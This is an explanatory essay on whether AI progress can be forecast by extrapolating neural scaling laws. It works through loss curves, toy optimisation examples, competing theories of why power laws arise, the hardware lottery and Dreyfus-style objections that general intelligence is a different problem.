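# Whether Progress in AI Can Be Extrapolated from Scaling Trends

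## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

AI systems have improved along smooth curves as developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power, and many forecasts of AI progress extend those curves into the future. One objection is that this treats progress as steady improvement toward a single best solution. A related objection is that general intelligence is a different kind of problem, which this kind of improvement will not solve.

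Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these raise "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how well the algorithms use it, roughly tenfold a year, a figure the researchers consider conservative. The dispute is about how much the next few tenfold increases will improve AI's capabilities.

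### Loss, descent and basins

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the practice of training large models, points out that nobody can game this number, because the only way to lower it is to predict the text better, with probabilities that match how often things happen.

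The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss at the current weights, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A model with a single weight, x, can show how this works. Suppose its loss is (x² − 1)². The slope at any point is 4x(x² − 1), and each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from x. At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so a run that starts there moves to 0.65, then to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, approaching 1. A run that starts at −0.5 approaches −1 instead. Both points are minima because the loss is zero there and any small move away raises it. Between them, the loss reaches a peak of 1 at x = 0. The slope at the peak is zero, so a run that starts exactly there never moves.

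The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a given descent procedure ends at that minimum. With very small steps, every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start leads to −1. Changing the procedure can change the basin. With the larger steps used above, descent from x = 2, where the slope is 24, crosses the hump to −0.4 and ends at −1.

These two valleys are equally deep, so anyone who wanted only to forecast the final loss could ignore which of them a run would enter. Adding 0.2x to the function makes the choice of valley matter, because the lowest loss is then about 0.2 in the right-hand valley and about −0.2 in the left-hand one. A run that starts at x = 0.5 still rolls into the right-hand valley and stops there, and the local slope does not show that the left-hand valley is deeper. People who worry that AI is in the wrong valley have this unequal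 case in mind.

### The scaling law

Gradient descent concerns one training run. A scaling law concerns many: it is a fitted formula that relates the loss a run reaches to the size of the run. For computing power it reads

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss at the end of training, and C is the compute, usually measured in arithmetic operations. E is the floor, the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. A sets the size of the gap between L and E, and the exponent a sets how quickly that gap shrinks as C grows.

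The floor exists because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives the example of a stranger's blog, full of odd word choices and the names of friends, which a good model may predict less well than a mathematics textbook. So E depends on the text as well as on the model, and a low loss on a passage does not mean that people would find it easy. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, reads C as "logical compute", which leaves out many details of how a real machine carries out the model's computation. Two laboratories at the same point on the curve can therefore spend quite different amounts of money.

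As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) sets out, the formula amounts to assuming that the loss above the floor falls in a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies that excess loss by 10^(−a), and halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the compute.

This improvement is slow in practice. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites the fit behind Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, in terms of compute alone. The resulting formula gives the loss as a floor of 1.69 plus two terms that shrink as compute grows, with exponents of about 0.15. The predicted loss is 2.01 at 10²³ operations and 1.91 at 10²⁴. That tenfold increase in compute removes about 0.1, or just under 5% of the loss, and the next removes only 0.07. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the excess above the floor,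 so halving that excess takes roughly a hundred times the compute.

An earlier fit, published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had a smaller exponent for compute, 0.050, according to KubeDojo's textbook chapter *The Scaling Laws*. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Their formula had no floor, so the 11% applies to the whole loss rather than only the part above a floor, and the two exponents can't be compared directly.

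Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* takes such small exponents as a sign that language models scale badly. Lu accepts that returns diminish, but sees the ordinary merit of scaling laws as making progress predictable anyway. Lu is more surprised that the laws carry over when the regime changes, and that progress stays active and economically meaningful despite the diminishing returns. Both views can be right, because a curve can be reliable even if each improvement takes a large increase in resources. Neither property settles how much a model's abilities improve when its loss falls by a tenth of a unit, since the formula has no term for abilities.

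The power law also holds only over a limited range. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau at small scale, where the model does little better than its best blind guess, then the power law, then the floor. The exponent is specific to the model family and interval that the researchers measured, and changing the data or training method can shift both the exponent and the floor. A scaling law therefore describes a recipe, meaning the architecture, objective, data and optimiser used to train a model. Forecasts within one recipe can be very good. The Marin project predicted the final loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2%, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for a smaller model in that family.

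*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* finds clear scaling laws only for the relation between model size, the amount of data from one fixed source, and the loss on held-out text from that source. The industry has since also applied the word "scaling" to better data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and letting models reason for longer before they answer. According to the essay, more resources do seem to help in all these cases, but the gains don't follow equally clear laws.

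### Three searches under one word

People on both sides describe AI progress as "optimisation". The word can refer to three different searches, and a "single basin" means something different in each.

**Training a network.** Gradient descent applies literally here. The single x is replaced by billions of weights (6.7 billion in the Delphi model just mentioned), and a computer can calculate both the loss and its slope. A random number called the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If there were a single basin, every seed would lead to the same minimum. It would be nearly as useful to a forecaster if different seeds led to different minima of about equal depth, as in the untilted example. Experimenters can test either claim by running the same training recipe several times with different seeds.

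Researchers search among training recipes by trying new architectures, optimisers and mixtures of data, and keeping what works. They have no gradient to follow, because nobody can take a derivative with respect to a change such as switching to a transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models). Testing each recipe takes at least one training run. Researchers can compare the resulting models by loss only if the models predict the same text.

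If this search has a single basin, small improvements to the present recipe will eventually lead to the best possible recipe. The history of optimisers gives some reason for caution about this. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that many optimisers, including plain gradient descent with momentum, could not keep reducing the loss at scale, and that smooth scaling became possible only with a later optimiser, Adam. A curve fitted to runs with a poor optimiser might have flattened early, and its apparent floor would have reflected the limits of the optimiser rather than a property of language.

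*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) gives the fullest published account of research as descent, though it covers science as a whole rather than AI scaling. It models science as a walk over a rugged landscape of theories. Each theory is scored on how much it fails to explain, how hard it is to calculate with, and how far it obscures the structure of nature, and lower scores are better. In this model, researchers take the steepest local improvement, so they settle in a local minimum, a theory that no small change improves. Habits of thought, inherited notation, peer review and funding keep them there. Some minima have very wide basins around them. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is so useful that small departures from it lead back to it. This is a persuasive picture of how a field gets stuck, but it remains an analogy. Mabrok offers no way to measure the score, so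 nobody can show that a lower minimum exists nearby.

Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came largely from many small changes that added up, and less from a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. This seems to point the other way, since steady descent in one great basin would produce the same pattern, but so would descent in a mediocre basin if the field had not yet reached the bottom.

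Of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, a factor of about three comes from better algorithms, meaning changes to the recipe. A forecaster who extends that trend assumes that researchers will keep improving the recipe at the past rate, which a scaling law fitted to a single recipe cannot guarantee.

**Searching for general intelligence.** Here no agreed loss exists. The best-developed formal candidate is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a reference point. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more:

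score(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(task)) · V(agent, task)

V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the task. The measure is defined exactly, but no algorithm can compute it. Approximations improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need rapidly increasing amounts to keep improving steadily. So a laboratory cannot measure how high its current systems score, let alone how fast the score is rising. Genewein and colleagues see a theoretical link between today's methods and this theory, because training a large model to predict varied data resembles an approximation of the theory's ideal predictor. But they call the arguments that today's methods can be extended all the way to superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive.

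Others doubt that there is any single height to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one linear quantity is arbitrary. If so, "the lowest point" has no meaning until someone chooses which goals count. Some people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, for example, answers no.

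For this search, the single-basin assumption is both that one measure of general intelligence exists and that lowering the training loss leads to its best value.

### The objections and the reply

The single-basin objection has no known founding text. In its strongest form, it holds that a fitted curve records a descent inside one valley and gives no information about any other. On this view, even a curve that predicts the next stretch of the descent well cannot show that this valley is the deepest. If general intelligence lies in another valley, continuing the descent will produce a very good system of the wrong kind.

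The different-problem view goes further. It holds that even if training reached the lowest possible loss, the result would be a perfect predictor of its training text but not a general intelligence. Some who hold this view, including the well-known sceptics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, want a different kind of system. Others deny that intelligence is something one optimises for.

People who train these models for a living have raised a milder version of the worry. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* observes that getting better at predicting web text at first improves everything, including mathematics and programming, because the web contains some of each. At larger scale, further improvement on web text should still help, but it adds extremely little to a model's ability to solve novel mathematical problems. Developers have responded by changing the data so that predicting it depends more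 directly on the skills they want. This supports much of the different-problem view for raw web text but weakens it considerably for the field as a whole, because developers can choose what their models learn to predict.

The best short case for extrapolation, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, grants for the sake of argument that language models are not enough and that general intelligence needs a new paradigm. It then estimates how long one would take to arrive, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait of t years so far will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally large advance should take about nine more years, with a 25% chance of coming within three. (On the usual form of the rule, the chance of waiting longer than s further years is t/(t + s), which is 75% for t = 9 and s = 3.) An advance as large as deep learning should take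 about sixteen years, with a 25% chance of coming within about five. These estimates are only as good as the rule, which uses a single interval as its data, and choosing a different landmark would change that interval.

The essay's other, more important argument is that laboratories have little reason to pursue a new paradigm while more compute still improves results under the old one. When it stops doing so, they will try existing alternatives, and progress will resume from where it stalled at about the same rate. If that is right, the trend can continue through a change of paradigm, and extrapolating it doesn't require assuming that the current paradigm will last. Astral Codex Ten supports this argument with a brief outline of history but no measurements.

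Extrapolators also have a practical reason for their method. Genewein and colleagues consider four routes to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves itself. Only scaling offers past data that anyone can use to fit a forecast, but having that data does not show that the trend will continue.

The objections also don't imply that progress will be slow, although people often raise them as if they did. *Foom & Doom 1* expects the dangerous kind of AI to come from a future paradigm unlike today's, and guesses that this paradigm will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence. On that view, forecasters who rely on the scaling curve could greatly underestimate future progress.

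## Theory: does extrapolation need a single basin?

Part of the single-basin objection is a logical claim that anyone can check on paper. If extrapolation needs a single basin, a search with many basins should have no smooth trend to extend. If a single basin is also enough to keep a trend going, a search with one basin should never break its trend. Small examples contradict both expectations. Another example, with two competing recipes, shows what the objection gets right.

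### Many basins, smooth trend

Each hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer through another set of weights. If we swap the third and seventh units in a layer of ten, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same ten numbers in a different order. The network still gives the same output for every input, but its list of weights has changed, so it is at a different point in the space that gradient descent searches.

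Ten units in a layer can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. If one order is a minimum, so are all the others, with exactly the same loss. (There are fewer distinct minima if two units are identical.) For a layer of a thousand units, the number of orders has 2,568 digits. So an ordinary network never has just one best point, and this includes the networks that follow scaling laws. As a layer gets wider, the number of equivalent minima grows factorially, while the loss at those minima can still fall smoothly. Experimenters have also measured whether low-loss paths connect different minima, but the scaling curve doesn't depend on the answer.

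A defender of the objection could fairly reply that these minima are mere copies, and that the worry was about valleys of unequal depth. The size of the difference in depth then matters. Suppose half the runs of a recipe end with a loss 0.01 higher than the rest. In the Chinchilla fit, going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations lowers the loss by about 0.1, so a scatter of 0.01 would barely blur the trend, while a scatter of 0.3 would hide it. To check for this, Zhao and Ren recommend repeating runs with different seeds and holding back some of the pilot sizes from the fit to see whether the curve predicts their losses.

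Similar outcomes don't show that the valleys are good ones, since every run might end in an equally mediocre one.

### One basin, broken trend

Now take a problem that really does have a single basin. A model predicts a quantity that depends on many independent features, and it gives feature i an adjustable weight wᵢ. The right weight is 1 for every feature, and feature i carries a signal of i^(−1.5), so later features matter less. The loss is

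Σ i^(−1.5) · (wᵢ − 1)²

This function is a bowl. With small enough steps, descent from any starting point ends at the same minimum.

A model of size N can use only the N strongest features, and the weights on the others stay at zero. Its error is the sum of the signals of the unused features, which is about 2N^(−0.5). This is a power law, so halving the error always takes four times as many features. The error is 0.2 with 100 features and 0.02 with 10,000.

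Suppose instead that there are only 10,000 features. The error is then about 2(N^(−0.5) − 0.01). A forecaster with pilot runs at N = 10 and N = 100 would measure 0.61 and 0.18, fit an exponent of 0.53, and see nothing odd. The fit predicts 0.053 at N = 1,000, where the true error is 0.043, and 0.016 at N = 10,000, where the true error is zero. The error falls faster than the fit predicts, and the trend ends at N = 10,000 because there is nothing left to learn.

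Multiplying out the formula gives 2N^(−0.5) − 0.02, which looks like a scaling law with a floor of −0.02. Here we could tell that this floor is wrong, because a squared error can't be negative. In language modeling, nobody knows the true floor, so a fitted floor that was 0.02 too low would look normal.

Zhao and Ren derive the general version, for any rate at which the signal fades and any last feature. They also treat a more realistic case, in which a model learns a feature once that feature has appeared in randomly drawn data. The error then leaves the power law and decays exponentially instead of abruptly hitting zero.

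### Two recipes whose curves cross

Suppose that a laboratory has two recipes, with losses of 1.8 + 2C^(−0.15) and 1.5 + 4C^(−0.15), where C is compute in arbitrary units.

| Compute C | Recipe A: 1.8 + 2C^(−0.15) | Recipe B: 1.5 + 4C^(−0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.51 | 2.92 |
| 10⁵ | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| 10⁶ | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 10⁸ | 1.93 | 1.75 |

The curves cross where 2C^(−0.15) = 0.3, at about C = 3.1 × 10⁵. A laboratory that compares recipes only on smaller runs will choose A every time. Its forecasts for A will be exact, but A will never get below 1.8. B reaches 1.8 at about C = 3.2 × 10⁷ and keeps improving.

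The objection is right that a curve can be accurate for one recipe and give no information about another. But for recipes that researchers already have, the solution is to extrapolate each one. B trails A by 0.41 at C = 10³, by 0.20 at 10⁴ and by 0.06 at 10⁵, so fitting both curves would predict the crossing. *DataDecide* (2025), which tests ways of choosing training data from small experiments, distinguishes between ranking the candidates at one small size, on the assumption that the winner stays ahead, and fitting a curve to each and comparing the extrapolations.

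Such reversals happen in practice, sometimes over a small range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times to repeat a limited stock of text during training. On data derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36.

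*ArchSpace* (2026) proposes comparing architectures at a series of increasing compute budgets. The largest runs use most of the compute, so the smaller ones add little to the total. One version of the method gives the new architecture the model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size that work best for the existing one. That seems reasonable for a close variant, but a very different architecture may need other settings and could look worse than it is. Comparisons of this kind also can't help with a recipe that nobody has thought of.

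### What extrapolation does require

The examples leave three requirements for extrapolation: the recipe must stay the same or change in ways the forecast allows for, the data must still contain structure that a larger model can learn, and repeated runs of the recipe must end at similar losses. A single basin is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these requirements.

In August 2026 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge gave a more practical list, drawn from experience of training models. It has five conditions:

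1. The objective must keep rewarding a closer match to the data. Predicting the next token does. Sorting pictures into categories may not, because a model can often do it well using a small part of the information in each picture.
2. The data must be complex at every level of detail, but learnable. If they are too simple, the model exhausts them. If too much of the detail is noise, there is nothing more to extract.
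3. The architecture must be able to express the patterns in the data, and must stay numerically stable as it grows.
4. The optimiser must be able to keep lowering the loss up to the limits that the data and architecture set.
5. The hardware and software must cope with training at that size.

Millidge concludes that smooth scaling is a regime that developers have to reach and then stay in, and that most attempts to scale something up fail. This would help explain why the field took so long to discover scaling, even though making a model bigger is easy to try.

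Some of these failures appear only at large scale, so they don't show up in the curve from small pilot runs. Millidge's example is a programming error that leaks a little information about the next token into the model's input. A small model may lack the capacity to find and use the leak, while a large one learns to exploit it and then collapses when it has to write text without it. A forecast from small runs therefore assumes that engineers will keep solving problems that did not appear in those runs.

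### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

None of this explains why the loss should follow a power law. With a good explanation, a forecaster would also know where to expect a bend. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. As recently as September 2026, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) described the origins of these laws as still debated. The main candidate explanations predict bends in different places.

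Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but a much shorter list of numbers, for pose, lighting and so on, might capture most of the difference between one face and another. Realistic inputs then lie on a kind of surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. The derivation has four steps:

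1. Cut the manifold into cells of side s. This takes about s^(−d) cells.
2. Let the network fit a straight line (or flat plane) to the true function inside each cell. A smooth function departs from its best straight line by an amount proportional to s².
3. The excess loss grows as the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. If N parameters pay for about N cells, then s is N^(−1/d), and the excess loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

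With d = 2, quadrupling the parameters halves the cell size and cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16. With d = 50, the same improvement takes 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times the parameters. High dimension therefore slows progress, but it also extends the trend over a wider range of model sizes, because even an enormous increase in size shrinks the cells only slightly. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest model size still on the power law grows in proportion to d.

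They tested the theory by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 input features. The dimension they measured inside the students matched the value implied by the exponent almost exactly. The theory fit language models less well. Their exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, since 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher when the function has a simple structure and is easier to learn. But such a loose limit is not much use for forecasting language models.

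On this account, the power law ends when the model starts to overfit a finite dataset or when only the randomness in the data remains. Sharma and Kaplan also raise the possibility of a manifold shaped like a pancake. Suppose it is wide in ten directions and very thin in ten more. While the cells are much larger than the pancake is thick, the model only has to divide the wide directions, so the loss falls as N^(−4/10). Once the cells are as small as the pancake is thick, the model has to divide all twenty directions, and the exponent drops to 4/20. A tenfold increase in model size, which used to remove 60% of the excess loss, now removes 37%, and the earlier part of the curve gives no sign of this change.

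The theory also implies that a new architecture would steepen the curve if it found a lower-dimensional description of the same data. In Zhao and Ren's more general version, an architecture would also do this if it reused its parameters more effectively from cell to cell. Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, have very similar exponents and differ mainly by a constant factor. They take this as a sign that the dimension is largely a property of the data and the task.

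### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills or facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most useful ones first, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

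A model that has learned the first n skills has excess loss only on text that requires a later skill. Adding up the frequencies of those later skills gives an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). The bowl-shaped example above is the same sum with α = 0.5. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size N as N^(−α). It falls more slowly with data. If a model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, the number of skills it can learn from D examples grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.5, the data exponent α/(α+1) is one third.

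To test whether the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each one, the network must determine whether three particular bits out of a hundred contain an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies follow a power law, so some appear much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, yet the average loss across puzzles fell smoothly. A smooth curve can therefore be the sum of many jumps. Results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the starting weights influence which puzzles a network learns. This is a small example of training runs that reach different solutions but still follow the same overall trend.

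Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Of seven models from the Pythia family, which researchers use to study scaling, the six smallest followed a power law with exponent 0.083 and the largest departed from it. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting one token usually draws on many skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theoretical model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. If skill frequencies fell as 1/k, the theoretical model would also predict no gain from size, which is wrong.

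On this theory, the curve bends wherever the distribution of skills on the list changes. If rare skills become scarce faster than under the power law, the loss falls more steeply for a while and then stops falling, as in the example with 10,000 features. If there is a long tail of skills that each matter a little, progress is slower but continues for longer. The order of the list also depends on the training data. Millidge points out that in raw web text, celebrity gossip comes long before advanced mathematics. Changing the data can therefore change what a model gains from the next increase in size, even with the same architecture.

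According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular idea is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word appears about 1/k as often as the most common. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), gives the most precise version of this idea so far. They measure two properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. From these they calculate the exponent for data, with no free parameters. The result closely matched the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is much stronger evidence than a fit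 made afterwards, but it covers only the exponent for data.

### Interference in too few dimensions

Another group of researchers argues that the power law would appear even if the data didn't follow one. A network represents a feature, such as a word or concept, as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the network's width, m. Only m directions can all be at right angles to one another. But a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most, so it lets the directions overlap, which is known as superposition. When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it becomes slightly active too, and this interference causes errors.

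In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to squeeze many features into m dimensions and then recover them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting a training term that shrinks or grows the weights. With little overlap, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest, as in the skills theory, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, the network stored all the features imperfectly, and the loss was proportional to 1/m whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

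The 1/m follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared overlaps of any vector of length 1 with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The error depends on the squared overlap, so doubling the width m halves the interference. In four families of real language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

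This trend has an end as well. However a network arranges F features in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between them is at least proportional to 1/m − 1/F. This bound has the same shape as the broken trend in the bowl-shaped example. It looks like a power law while m is far below F, and reaches zero when every feature has its own dimension. The end seems to be far off. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* reports that the overlaps keep shrinking as models widen, with no sign of levelling out, which suggests that language needs many more features than today's models have dimensions. Widening models may stop being worth the money before developers reach that end, and Liu and colleagues think it is becoming inefficient.

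Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this result with two others. Layers of a transformer behave much like repeated noisy estimates of the same correction, so averaging over ℓ layers leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. And the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, makes learning slow down as the model grows more confident, so the error from unfinished training falls as the cube root of training time τ:

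L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3)

For a network with the best ratio of width to depth and the best balance between size and data, the excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute. This fits the Chinchilla data well. The explanation of the cube root is less settled. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* finds the predicted growth of scores in some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to each other, but not in the final layer, which outputs the probabilities.

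Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If the exponents come from the data, then any change to the training data can change the slope of the curve, and a fit to last year's mixture may be misleading. If they come from the softmax and the geometry of overlapping directions, then changes to the data or minor changes to the architecture mostly shift the curve without changing its slope. Liu and Gore note that Muon, a newer optimiser, fits the second pattern because it speeds up training by a constant factor compared with Adam, with a similar exponent.

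Both explanations may hold at different times. According to Liu and Gore, the statistics of language imply an exponent for data of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Later in training, the exponent is about one third. This is already one known bend towards faster improvement, and a forecast fitted only to the early part would have underestimated progress.

Liu and Gore also argue that training is limited more by the number of steps than by the supply of fresh text, so developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing good data. The Wikipedia experiment is a reason for some caution, since the larger model did worse with 36 repetitions than with 24. More generally, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) expresses doubt that derivations can fully account for the variety of measured exponents.

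Liu expects no plateau above the floor at any finite scale, as long as the design stays the same. More surprisingly, Liu also claims that a new design could make the curve steeper. If layers built on each other's work instead of averaging, the excess loss might fall as C^(−1/5). If the model could first narrow down which tokens were plausible, it might fall as C^(−1/3). With both changes it might fall as C^(−1/2), so halving the excess would take 4 times the compute instead of 64. Nobody has built such a model, and Liu presents these as hopeful guesses, but they illustrate what a better valley in the space of recipes could look like. If such a design worked, the present curve would be too pessimistic.

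### How research settles on one recipe

Steeper curves may be possible even if researchers haven't found them yet. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

The main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for computing slopes in a many-layered network, by 1963, and reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with deep convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Yet most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until decades later. Ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Popular programming languages such as LISP were better suited to the rival approach of writing down knowledge as logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers began to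 train networks on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and film. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Neural networks would have looked like a poor recipe to anyone extrapolating from their performance on 1990s hardware. Those results were on the left-hand side of the graph of crossing curves, and moving right was too expensive.

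Hooker argues that specialised chips now make it more expensive to pursue unconventional methods. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30–80 million, so manufacturers build for methods that already have a market. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the transformer, which suits graphics chips unusually well and so attracts more investment, better tools and larger experiments. After a while, its dominance can seem inevitable.

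Social pressure may add to this. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, argued at the TED AI conference that the field exploits what it has and explores too little, and so is almost certainly missing better solutions (reported by VentureBeat). He recalled that just before the transformer appeared, researchers kept making small adjustments to the previous design.

These arguments show that the search among recipes is biased, but they can't show that a better recipe exists. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and doesn't claim that deep networks are the wrong path. *The Giant Hippocampus* also grants that the hardware lottery doesn't prove that any alternative is better.

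Lock-in makes the next few years of progress within the current valley easier to predict, even though it may be trapping the field there. Extrapolation needs a stable recipe, and billions of dollars of specialised hardware help to keep it stable. The risk is that a change, when it comes, may be abrupt. Deep networks had existed for decades before they took over in the 2010s, and a forecaster following the leading methods of the time would have had no trend from which to predict their rise.

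## Arguments that intelligence is a different kind of problem

Some critics of scaling argue that the present recipe will fall short because achieving general intelligence is a different kind of problem from predicting text. A better recipe may exist that nobody has tried, but that alone doesn't mean the present one will fail.

Critics of scaling disagree about what is wrong with it. The mildest view is that laboratories need a different method, usually one with a different architecture or different data. A stronger view is that they have the wrong objective, so even a perfect predictor of text would lack something essential. The strongest view is that intelligence is not an optimisation problem, either because trying to optimise for it doesn't work or because there is no single quantity to optimise.

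These views have different consequences for forecasts. If the current method is wrong, progress may stall until someone finds a new one. If the training objective is wrong, the loss could keep falling exactly as predicted while the abilities people care about stop improving. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, it has no single trend to extrapolate.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The oldest of these arguments is compatible with all three views. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the first decade of AI research and found that progress in game playing, problem solving and translation had stalled after early success. In 1956, for example, a program played legal but weak chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, programs used a full-sized board but still played poorly.

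Two researchers of the time, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus replied, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The argument runs as follows:

1. A method can bring people closer to a goal without being able to reach it.
2. Early improvements look much the same whether or not the method can go all the way.
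3. Early improvements therefore give no assurance that the method will reach the goal.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) restates this argument for modern AI. She argues that it is a mistake to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, an error the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy. People had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. According to Mitchell, the obstacle has always been common sense, which people use without noticing. But she also reported that researchers still disagreed about whether bigger networks and more data could give machines real understanding.

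The conclusion is correct but modest, since improvement can be evidence of eventual success without guaranteeing it. The analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon persuades mainly because we know how far away the moon is, and a 20-metre tree covers about a twenty-millionth of that distance. Nobody knows what fraction of the distance to general intelligence AI has covered.

Dreyfus also predicted that programs would do well at rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers, but would make little progress on complex formal problems such as chess, and none on activities without fixed rules, such as using natural language. He thought major advances in those last two areas would need an entirely different sort of computer. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, largely by searching through far more moves, an approach Dreyfus had thought inadequate. Progress on language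 took longer. It required switching from hand-written rules to learning from examples and then scaling up the new method, which still ran on digital computers.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) considers a version of the analogy with towers and hot-air balloons, and admits to having once believed it applied to language models. Carlini objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the moon, while nobody knows of such a law for language models. Critics have instead named a series of things they said models would never do, and models have since done many of them.

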